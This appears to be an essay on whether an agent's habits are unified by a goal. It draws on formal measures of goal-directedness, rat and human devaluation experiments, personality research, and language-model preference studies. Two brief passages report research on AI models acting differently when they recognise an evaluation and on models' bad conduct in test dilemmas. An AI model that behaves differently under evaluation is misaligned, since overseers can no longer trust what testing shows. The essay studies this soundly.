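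A constant utility function couldn't establish this result, because it makes every behaviour equally good. Random behaviour can't be uniquely optimal either, because a random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if the mixture is optimal, so is each policy in it.

McGregor and colleagues describe their result as, in a sense, a "no-go theorem". In their setting, no behavioural test can detect agents, because even complete knowledge of what a system *would* do doesn't distinguish them from other deterministic systems. Knowing how the woman would respond to hypothetical fences and lectures therefore can't identify her goal unless we also restrict the goals and beliefs we are willing to attribute to her.

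We also cannot expect a bad attribution to break down over time. McGregor and colleagues show that if a combination of goal and beliefs fits a system now, an updated version will still fit it later. The update assumes that the system has not yet succeeded. Suppose the woman wants at least one good drawing of an orchid to reach a museum, and has posted one that she thinks is 90 per cent likely to arrive. When she decides what to do next, she should reason as if that drawing were lost, because if it arrives, nothing she does now can affect whether her goal is met.

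### The intentional stance

McGregor and colleagues were inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described the *intentional stance* as predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We could instead take the *physical stance* and predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of. We usually take the physical stance towards planets and the intentional stance towards animals. According to Okasha, Dennett thought that we should ask only whether it is useful to study behaviour as if it came from beliefs and desires, and that it is a mistake to ask whether it *really* does.

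This suggests what is wrong with the attribution used to prove the theorem. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't show which attributions are better than others, and suspect it is rarely helpful to suppose that an agent believes it must do exactly what it does. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), also stresses that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent.

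In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) made usefulness more precise by comparing two kinds of description. A *device* description specifies how a system responds to its inputs. An *agent* description specifies a goal, from which we work out what a mostly rational system would do to reach it. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola, so physics describes it better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near this temperature". The network that chose moves for the Go-playing program AlphaGo simply reacted to the board, but it is much easier to say that it wanted to win at Go than to list all the numbers inside it.

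They tested the idea with a triangle that could move in four directions on a grid containing four coloured balloons. The device descriptions said how the triangle responded to whatever was in front of it, given its last move. Each agent description made one of the balloons its goal and allowed for some mistakes. Starting from even odds, they used Bayes' rule to calculate which kind of description made the observed path more probable. Their results imply approximately these odds:

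| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Nearly 300 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy path was stronger evidence of a goal than the straight one because it was longer and the balloon was harder to reach. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent keeps the same goal, the device description was about a trillion times better. When they allowed the goal to change occasionally, the agent description was overwhelmingly better. So whether behaviour looks purposeful can depend on whether we assume that an agent's goals can change, which matters for someone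 whose purpose is still developing.

Comparing descriptions by length gives the bare function no advantage, since stating it takes as long as stating the whole policy. But length depends on the language used. A sufficiently powerful language for describing devices could express a general program for pursuing goals, so a device description would exceed the corresponding agent description by at most the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting the time needed to compute a prediction as well as the length of the description. They accept that the resulting probability depends partly on the observer.

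### Measuring how well a goal predicts

Instead of asking whether a system is an agent, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a goal predicts its decisions. An agent may pursue a goal badly, so they need a prediction for every level of success. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the agent except its goal and how well it does. They call the resulting measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG:

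MEG(π, *U*) = the largest value, over π′, of E[ Σ ( log π′(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here π is the policy the agent follows, and π′ is one of the maximally random policies for the utility function *U*. The sum covers each decision *d*, made in circumstances *s* with *n* options, and E is the average over what the agent does. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the decision, and the second measures how well a random guess would.

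Suppose that a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best π′ also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. With natural logarithms:

- The goal's prediction scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
- A blind guess scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.
- The mouse's MEG is the difference, which is about 0.19.

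A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, because the measure detects any consistent relation to the goal, including avoidance.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the triviality proof by limiting which outcomes a goal may refer to. If the goal could refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. This is like counting only where the woman's walks end and how long they are. But if the permitted outcomes leave out whatever the agent cares about, its score will be misleadingly low.

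In one of their experiments, an agent crossed a grid to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the region, the agent's score for its true goal fell, because doing well became easier and so was weaker evidence that the agent was trying. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because it always went to the nearest squares in the region and looked as if it wanted only those. The goal that best explained its behaviour was therefore narrower than the one it had. Someone who observed the woman in a single valley might conclude that she cared only about the plants in that valley.

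They also proved that if an agent can influence a final result only through an intermediate one, it will look at least as directed towards the intermediate result as towards the final one. For example, if the woman can influence her book only through her drawings and notes, she will look at least as interested in making them as in finishing the book. So Okasha's difficulty about the salmon, which seems to aim at both the stream and spawning, remains even when directedness is measured precisely.

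### When the goal is out of reach

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise the measure by imagining a mouse that searches for cheese in a maze without any. Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, so its MEG with respect to cheese is 0. The salmon that heads for a missing stream would also score 0 for reaching the stream. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that MEG measures evidence for a goal, and that finding none is not evidence that the agent lacks the goal. This is fair, but it implies that a purely behavioural score may miss a real goal.

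Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely we should specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not tomorrow. Goals are even harder to attribute when there is a second mouse. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. We would have to model what each expects the other to do, and the computation soon becomes impractical.

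They conclude that measures of goal-directedness are not objective and show only how well a formal model fits a system. The second claim seems right, but the first doesn't follow from it. We choose which outcomes to consider, but after that, how well a goal predicts behaviour doesn't depend on who does the calculation.

### Unknown beliefs and unknown goals

Even if we know an agent's goal, we may not be able to predict what it will do in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B, and wants patients to be healthy. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works for patients with each of two levels of blood pressure. Patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The system's experience is compatible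 with at least two models of how the treatments work:

| | A works for | B works for | The system chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20 per cent | 80 per cent | B |
| Second model | 80 per cent | 40 per cent | A |

We know the system's goal and its experience, but not which model it uses. Its past behaviour narrows down what it might prefer. On a scale from −1 to 1, the evidence places B's advantage over A between −0.4 and 0.8, so the system could still choose either. Bellot and colleagues prove that the evidence rules out a choice in some other cases, and that observing a system in more environments gives tighter limits.

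The analysis also covers a system that has learned a goal other than the patients' health. If we can assume nothing about how the two are related, we can't infer the system's preferences in new conditions from its past behaviour. If we assume that the system's own goal is satisfied at least 90 per cent of the time when a patient is healthy, B's advantage lies between −0.64 and 0.82. This assumption makes past behaviour somewhat informative again, but it has to come from a source other than the choices we are trying to explain.

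*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a result in the opposite direction. If we know an agent's utility function, and the agent responds almost perfectly to many changes in its environment, including changes that hide information from it, then in almost all cases we can infer from its responses approximately how it believes the relevant causes work. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions. The agent must observe everything relevant, maximise perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter must be able to design those environments. Knowing either the goal or the beliefs helps us find the other, but with people and animals we usually have to guess both.

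The predictions about the woman relied on such guesses too. If she stays at home on the night of the lecture, she may not care about botany, or she may think the lecturer knows only about tropical plants. We can find out by asking what she had heard about him, but then we are using further evidence about her beliefs as well as her choices to go out or stay in.

Two further problems affect any attempt to infer goals from behaviour. First, as Arghal and colleagues note, an agent may have a goal but fail because it lacks the ability to achieve it. To address this, Rajcic and Søgaard describe an approach that measures the agent's abilities separately and then assesses how fully it uses them. Second, an agent may behave differently during a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that standard methods for inferring goals assume this doesn't happen, and that a finite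 number of observations may not identify the goal of an agent that recognises when someone is evaluating it. The woman, too, might go to the lecture only because she knows her friend is curious whether she will.

### When a goal is better than a list

Any set of habits fits some goal, so a good fit alone doesn't show that the habits are unified. We should look at what the goal implies about new conditions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Zachary Kenton and colleagues' definition of agents as systems that would change their policy if they knew that their actions had different effects. Jørgensen and colleagues likewise call something a non-trivial agent only if it would behave differently in at least some cases where the rest of the world worked differently. The bare function gives no reason to expect such a change, because it scores the woman's actions without regard to their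 effects. The same walk still gets the highest score even after all the plants have died.

A reasonable standard is that a goal unifies habits in a substantive sense only if it predicts new behaviour with less information than the list of habits needs. Suppose each new kind of situation gives the woman two options, so that extending the list to cover it takes one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose also that it takes 40 bits to state her goal and the beliefs we need to apply it.

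- If the goal predicts her choice correctly nine times in ten, correcting its errors costs about 0.47 bits per situation. It saves the other 0.53 bits, so it becomes cheaper than the list after 76 kinds of situation.
- If it is right only six times in ten, it saves about 0.03 bits per situation and becomes cheaper only after nearly 1,400.

The figure of 40 bits is invented, and a different language would give a different one. But the calculation still gives us a reply to the defender of the list, who wanted to keep adding entries such as "goes out in the evening for botanists". The defender can match every prediction this way, but only by making the list longer each time. As with Peirce's developing purposes, we also have to state the goal before we see the behaviour.

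Passing this test doesn't prove that a goal is responsible. If a childhood illness made her restless and shy, that fact might also predict a lot of new behaviour from little information, as the law of gravity does for a marble. The goal therefore has to do better than both the bare list and the best rival explanation. It has an advantage where she changes her behaviour to preserve a result, such as by looking for the same orchids elsewhere, because restlessness gives her no reason to do that.

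We may also have good evidence that habits are unified before we know exactly what unifies them. Partway along the path on which the triangle switched targets, Orseau and colleagues could rule out one balloon but couldn't tell which of the others it was heading for. "Writing a book on the local plants" and "learning about the local plants" make nearly the same predictions until the book is in print. Both predict her behaviour much better than the list does, so being unsure which is correct gives us no reason to doubt that her habits belong together.

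### What inner evidence would add

If we could look inside the woman, we could test for unity more directly. If a single inner state guided her walks, her drawing and her choice of Latin books, changing it should change all three. If three separate states happened to suit the same book, we could change one without changing the others. Inner evidence could also distinguish a salmon heading for a missing stream from one that is lost. MacDermott and colleagues think that understanding how a neural network works might reveal which outcomes it is directed towards, and that such conclusions might hold up better in new conditions.

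Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals can be found in this way. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers, or weights, which task it had learned, but the program did no better than chance. They argue that the same goal can take many different forms inside a system. Their experiment shows that weights can be hard to read, but a network's activity during a task may be more informative. Arghal and colleagues, for example, have decoded parts of a language model's plans from its activity. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite evidence that mice can keep track of their progress through a task without representing its goal explicitly, so looking for a representation of the end state might miss what guides them.

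Their most interesting objection is that a goal may depend partly on what is outside the agent. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. Even a perfect record of its brain might not show whether its goal was cheese or yellowness. To find out, we would have to offer it a yellow block and some white cheese. The same is true of the woman's early years. If we found an inner state that slowed her down whenever she passed an unfamiliar plant, we would know that something was guiding her walks, but not whether it was an interest in plants or in anything unfamiliar. We could test this by putting unfamiliar beetles on the path and seeing whether she slowed down for them too.

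## How unified habits are found to be in animals, people and language models

Putting beetles on the path would tell us what guides one of the woman's habits, but not how her habits are related to one another. To learn that, we have to change something and see what else changes. Psychologists have compared behaviour across situations for about a century. AI researchers have recently begun to do the same with language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions or carry out tasks. Hardly any of these researchers were studying final causes, so we have to work out which account of unity their results support.

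### Pressing for food the rat no longer wants

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food seems to act for the sake of the food. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested whether it does. They trained rats to press for one kind of food, and also gave them another kind that didn't depend on pressing. They then made some of the rats averse to the food they had worked for, and the others averse to the free food. Finally, they let the rats press again without delivering food, so the rats couldn't learn anything new about the results of pressing. The rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. Both groups had acquired equally strong aversions, so a general loss of appetite doesn't explain the difference. The rats had evidently learned which food the lever produced.

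Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation, and pressing that continues after it is a habit in their narrow sense. Adams found the classic example in 1982, when practice seemed to detach rats' pressing from its goal. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less after the devaluation, but rats that had earned it with 500 presses kept pressing.

Later experiments showed that the amount of practice is only part of the explanation. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn food only while a 30-second tone played. They were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, although rats that are free to press throughout a long session can form a habit after about 360. In a further experiment, some rats could earn food during every tone and others during only half of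 the tones. Only the first group formed a habit, although both had the same number of rewarded presses. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once they can predict the reward. But when the signal was the lever sliding into the cage, rats formed a habit under both arrangements, and Bouton can't fully explain why.

Dickinson instead proposed that, with long practice, an animal presses at such a steady rate that it no longer experiences any connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets. On both explanations, the same activity can be goal-directed or habitual, depending on how the animal learned it.

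Results also vary between laboratories. Bar Or and Klavir (2021), in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, found that mice could no longer adjust an action they had practised extensively. But *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats trained to press for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. A 2019 review, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, also notes that many studies found no habits even after extensive training.

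The rats that stopped pressing are good evidence that goals help to cause behaviour, because we could have predicted that they would stop from what they now wanted but not from their past presses. This supports Okasha's suggestion that goal-directed animals represent their goals. The rats that kept pressing fit the selected-effect theory better, since their pressing persisted because of what it used to achieve. An animal can therefore have some actions that serve its present goals and others left over from goals it no longer has. Bouton also reports that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make a habit goal-directed again, so the habit had suppressed the goal's influence without erasing it. Similarly, the woman might study Latin every evening at home without thinking about it, and realise only on holiday that she has no more catalogues to read.

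However, Peirce and Dewey used "habit" much more broadly. In Peirce's sense, the circumstances that trigger a habit can include being hungry for a particular food, so the rat that stops pressing also has a habit, which is to press *when that food is worth having*. An animal that forms no habits in the narrow sense during an experiment may therefore still have habits in the broad sense. These experiments also test how one action relates to one result, so they don't show whether a rat's pressing, grooming and nest-building serve the same end.

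### People who stop when the reason stops

Psychologists expected practice to have the same effect on people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had practised pressing keys for snacks over three days kept pressing after they had eaten their fill, whereas people who had practised for one day pressed less. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), De Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried to produce the same shift in five experiments with 304 people.

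| What people did | How the result lost its value | Least and most practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks (74 people) | Experimenters disconnected one wrist | 2 and 33 trials per signal |
| Pressed pedals to avoid loud noises (72) | Experimenters removed one earphone | 4 and 96 trials per signal |
| Pressed keys to win coins (43) | A "stock market crash" made some coins cost points | 32 and 160 trials per signal |
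| Pressed keys for snacks in New York (64) | People ate as much of one snack as they wanted | About 1,900 and 8,600 presses |
| Pressed keys for snacks in Amsterdam (51) | People ate as much of one snack as they wanted | About 2,100 and 11,400 presses |

More practice did not reliably make people less flexible in any of the experiments. In the shock experiment, people responded 74 per cent less to the signal that had become harmless and only 2 per cent less to the other signal. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of practice (*p* = 0.062), but the people with the most practice adapted about as well as those with the least.

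De Wit and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have trained people for long enough. They cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. They also cite a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, but did not do so in a meeting room.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a test in which responding prevented the reward, and three days of practice still produced no habit. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, practice made responses feel more automatic to people but did not make them less sensitive to what the responses achieved.

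The best evidence for a shift comes from *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (Gera, Barak and Schonberg, 2023). The researchers gave people a phone game in which they could search for gold, worth real money, at any time of day. On the third day for some players and the tenth for others, the warehouse for the gold was full, so further visits cost a little and earned nothing. The researchers' statistical model implies that visits fell to about 12 per cent of the previous day's level after short practice, but only to 23 and 28 per cent in the two groups with long practice. However, average scores on a planned measure of each player's flexibility were nearly the same after short and long practice (0.47 and 0.45, where 1 means fully goal-directed). The shift is therefore probably real but modest, and even the players with long practice made far fewer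 visits when there was nothing to gain.

A habit is also difficult to tell from a goal that the experimenter has overlooked. In some repetitions of the snack experiment, many people kept pressing after only one day of practice, and the researchers concluded that they had formed habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later, or were pressing because they were bored. They therefore used money, and made one of the results lose money instead of earning it. Of 107 people, 71 adapted strongly and 36 adapted less. Those 36 included 24 of the 55 people with short practice but only 12 of the 52 with long practice, the reverse of what habit theory predicts. People who still found the devalued result more appealing also tended to adapt less (a correlation of 0.32).

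A person who keeps working for something she no longer wants may therefore be working for something else. De Wit and colleagues add that even when devaluation succeeds, someone may persist either because her habit is strong or because her ability to act on her goals is weak.

On the whole, these experiments suggest that people's simple, practised actions stay connected to what they currently want. This supports accounts such as Bratman's, in which people can revise even a settled routine when it no longer serves a purpose. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether a person's wants fit together. The experimenters also told people what to aim for, so the goal had a designer.

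### Honest in one place and dishonest in another

For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in classrooms, at home, in games and in athletic contests. In one kind of test, children marked their own work with an answer key, not knowing that the researchers had recorded their original answers.

If honesty were a single trait, a child who cheated in one setting should usually have cheated in the others. But the average correlation between different kinds of test was only about 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that one result perfectly predicts the other. Results on one kind of test therefore accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation between children on another. Children behaved more consistently when the temptations were very similar. Copying from an answer key on one test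 had a correlation of roughly 0.7 with copying from a key on another, but only about 0.3 with adding extra answers to a timed test. Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn honest and dishonest habits in particular situations and do not have a general trait of honesty.

The psychologist Walter Mischel extended this conclusion to personality in general. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), he reviewed decades of research and found that correlations between a measure of someone's personality and what they did in a given situation seldom exceeded about 0.3.

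Seymour Epstein replied in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that a single act is a poor measure of anyone, just as a single question is a poor measure of what a student knows. He had people record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. One day was a weak guide to another, but averages over about two weeks often had correlations above 0.8. A standard formula shows why this can happen. If single acts have a correlation of *r*, then averages of *k* acts have a correlation of

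*r*ₖ = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

With *r* = 0.23 and *k* = 14, this gives 0.81. The formula assumes that the acts are equally good samples of the same tendency. If they are, even someone who knew a child's long-run average exactly could predict a single act with a correlation of only √0.23, or about 0.48. So Epstein and Mischel could both be right, because Epstein was predicting averages and Mischel was interested in particular occasions.

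Averaging also reveals much more consistency over time than across different kinds of behaviour. In *Beyond Déjà Vu in the Search for Cross-Situational Consistency* (1982), Mischel and Philip Peake measured the conscientiousness of 63 college students through many behaviours, such as punctuality and neat note-taking. Even after they averaged each behaviour over several occasions, the correlations between different behaviours averaged only about 0.13, so a student who is always punctual may still always take messy notes.

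William Fleeson's *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001) shows that a person's behaviour can vary widely around a stable average. Fleeson had students describe their current behaviour five times a day for about two weeks. Most were sometimes very talkative and sometimes very quiet, yet their average talkativeness hardly changed from one week to the next.

These results count against the expectation that a person with one virtue will have the rest. Aristotle could answer that schoolchildren are still learning and that he never thought full virtue was common. Dewey's idea of "pigeon-hole" minds fits the results more naturally, because it describes a child who is honest at games but not in arithmetic.

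However, consistency is not the same as unity of purpose. A boy who cheats whenever he needs a good mark, but never when he is playing with friends, would score as inconsistent in honesty, yet he may just want to please his father. The woman who draws plants stays at home most evenings but goes out to hear a botanist. That outing would make her look less consistently unsociable, although it was one of our best reasons for thinking that she was writing a book. A stable average may also come from temperament, which can cause a person's habits without giving them a common purpose.

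A better sign of organisation is a stable pattern of differences between situations. Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright looked for one in *Intraindividual Stability in the Organization and Patterning of Behavior* (1994), based on long observation of children at a summer camp. One child might become aggressive when adults told him off but not when other children teased him, while another did the opposite. Many children kept their own pattern throughout the summer. A goal shared by a child's habits could produce such a pattern, but so could a learned fear of adults. To tell these apart, the researchers would have had to find out what each child was trying to achieve, and then see whether the aggression stopped when it no longer achieved that aim.

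### Do a language model's choices fit one scale?

It is much easier to put the same question to a language model thousands of times than to a child. Each trial can also start afresh, which avoids the slight influence that people's earlier choices have on their later ones.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a person being happy for ten minutes and an animal being rescued, and then looked for a utility function that fitted the choices. The 510 outcomes form about 130,000 pairs, so a function that gives each outcome one number is much shorter than a list of choices. The choices of larger and more capable models fitted such a function better, and circular preferences became very rare in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models acquire increasingly coherent values as they grow.

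A function that fits a fixed set of outcomes may still fail when the outcomes change. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?*, a study from the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) lab, by making one property of an outcome stronger or weaker. They turned each of 100 outcomes into a seven-step "ladder". In one ladder, the original outcome, "A human is happy for ten minutes", was the fourth step, the first was a faint flicker of contentment, and the seventh was a happiness more intense than any the person had felt before.

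When models compared two outcomes on the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then had the models compare each outcome with 30 fixed alternatives from outside the ladder, 20 times each. As the outcomes on a ladder get better, a model should never become less likely to choose them over the same alternative. If it does, its preferences can form a circle. For example, it could prefer a happier person to a happy one, and a happy person to an alligator's rescue, but the alligator's rescue to the happier person.

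Across 16 versions of the models, the choices kept the right order on all seven steps only 59.5 per cent of the time, and the averages for individual versions ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, an illustrated summary of the study, gives an example in which GLM-4.5-Hybrid compared human happiness with saving one alligator from death. The model became less likely to choose the human when the happiness rose from the sixth step to the seventh.

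Some models can reason in writing before they answer, and this usually helped:

| Model | Right order without reasoning | Right order with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus-4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Size helped much less consistently. GPT-5.4 is larger than GPT-5.4-Mini but did worse both with and without reasoning. This doesn't directly refute Mazeika and colleagues, who used different tests. Ajayi and colleagues also note that companies often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. There are stronger models now, so the percentages may be out of date.

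The test is strict, because one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure. Seven different scores in random order would rise all the way only once in 5,040 times, so even the lowest average of 10.1 per cent shows a good deal of order. On average, the scores came very close to a steadily rising curve. But a flat line also passes. A model that always chose whichever option came first would produce one, because the researchers presented each pair equally often in both orders. The curves for Opus-4.6 were notably flat, which may have helped it to come top.

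Another, more charitable explanation of the dips is that the models have preferential gaps, which would make their preferences incomplete rather than contradictory. If a model has no settled preference between human happiness and an alligator's life, making the person a little happier may not give it one, just as an extra dollar didn't decide the choice between the Fabergé egg and the album. But the experiment required an answer every time, and an arbitrary answer could produce a dip.

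Ajayi and colleagues suggest that a model may respond to different features of the wording in each comparison. This resembles Walasek and Brown's view that people compare options by values that vary with the situation. Ajayi and colleagues also found that the models' preferences were less orderly on religion and personal freedom than on the survival of animals, and suspect that models have absorbed human disagreements about these subjects. This is plausible, but the study had only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom. The evidence supports describing these models as having many fairly orderly preferences, and counts against attributing to them a single utility function that settles every new case.

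### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues used a task more like pursuing a goal than choosing between two sentences is. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a particular square in a maze, one step at a time. They then compared its moves with its internal activity, which purely behavioural measures of goal-directedness leave out.

The model usually headed for the right square, but made more mistakes in larger and more complicated mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and finish, made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the model was responding to the goal's location rather than to a familiar layout.

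When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. After the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves took it towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Like the infant who reaches for the old hiding place, the model seemed to have a goal and an older tendency that sometimes interfered with it.

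To find out what the model "believed" about a maze, the researchers trained a separate program to reconstruct a map of the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were the best available on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9 per cent made sense on that map. Some apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been due to the model's inaccurate picture of the maze.

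This evidence is weaker than it first appears. About 87 per cent of the model's moves matched the real maze, a higher share than matched the reconstructed map. In an open maze, two of the four possible moves often lead equally directly to the goal, so a mistaken move will sometimes suit an inaccurate map by luck. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity in a single layer, at the points from which they had read the map, its moves did not change. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, at the description of the maze or just before the answer. They therefore could not show that the reconstructed map was guiding the model. The study supports explaining the model's behaviour by a goal together with beliefs. However, the goal came from the researchers' instructions, and the pull of the key shows that it did not control everything the model did.

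### Teaching reasons

How people train a model may also affect whether its behaviour is unified. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has found mixed results.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The training almost eliminated one model's own bad conduct in a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas. It carried over surprisingly far, since giving good advice is different from behaving well oneself. Training models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems that act well, also helped. When the researchers trained a model directly on cases resembling the test, it did better on that test but no better in separate audits.

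The last result resembles Hartshorne and May's account, in which children learn what to do in particular situations. The results for advice and principles are closer to Peirce's idea that a general conception can unite separate reactions. They also fit Aristotle's distinction between merely doing just acts and knowing why one does them.

But such transfer is unreliable. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), writes that alignment training, which is meant to make models act as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often affected only a narrow range of situations. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods work much better than others, because Lindsey was describing how such efforts usually turn out. Together, the two reports suggest that training a model to behave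 well in many separate cases doesn't automatically give it a unified character.

### A shared goal or similar training?

Even when training does transfer, a shared goal is only one possible explanation. Good advice and good conduct may involve much of the same language, so training on one could affect the other without giving the model a single aim. A model's preferences may also be consistent because the people whose writing it learned from ranked things in similar ways. The same problem arises for people. A child may be honest at home and at school because she cares about honesty, or because she has strict parents and a strict teacher.

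Outcome devaluation doesn't completely solve this problem. If the woman heard that someone else had published an excellent book on the local plants, she might stop both her walks and her Latin. This would show that both depended on the value of a new book. But they might depend on it separately, just as two people with the same ambition would each be disappointed by the news.

A better experiment would vary the goal and the training independently. Suppose researchers teach a language model to manage an imaginary garden. They use graded practice to teach it not to put down slug pellets, which could harm the frogs, and to water the roses in the evening, which has nothing to do with the frogs. They use written instructions to teach it to leave the grass long, which gives the frogs shelter. They then retrain the model, using only decisions about slug pellets, to stop giving any weight to the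 frogs' safety.

| What connects the habits | The long grass (same goal, different training) | The roses (different goal, same training) |
|---|---|---|
| A shared goal of protecting frogs | The model starts mowing | It waters them as before |
| Similar training | It leaves the grass long | It may water them differently |
| Nothing | It leaves the grass long | It waters them as before |

The researchers would have to repeat this with many goals and different wording, because pellets and grass might be connected only by the word "frog". They should also check that the model still knows that frogs shelter in long grass, since losing that belief could change its decision about the grass even if it kept the goal. If altering one internal state then changed the decisions about pellets and grass but not those about roses, they would have much stronger evidence for a single goal than Arghal and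 colleagues got.

Researchers could run a similar test on rats by teaching them several ways to get the same food in different cages and on different schedules. They can't assign people different childhoods, but they could study people whose main project suddenly loses its point, such as scholars who learn that a rival has published first. If a scholar's reading, travel and daily timetable all changed, including habits she had acquired long before the project, while unrelated habits of the same age continued, the project had probably unified the habits that changed.
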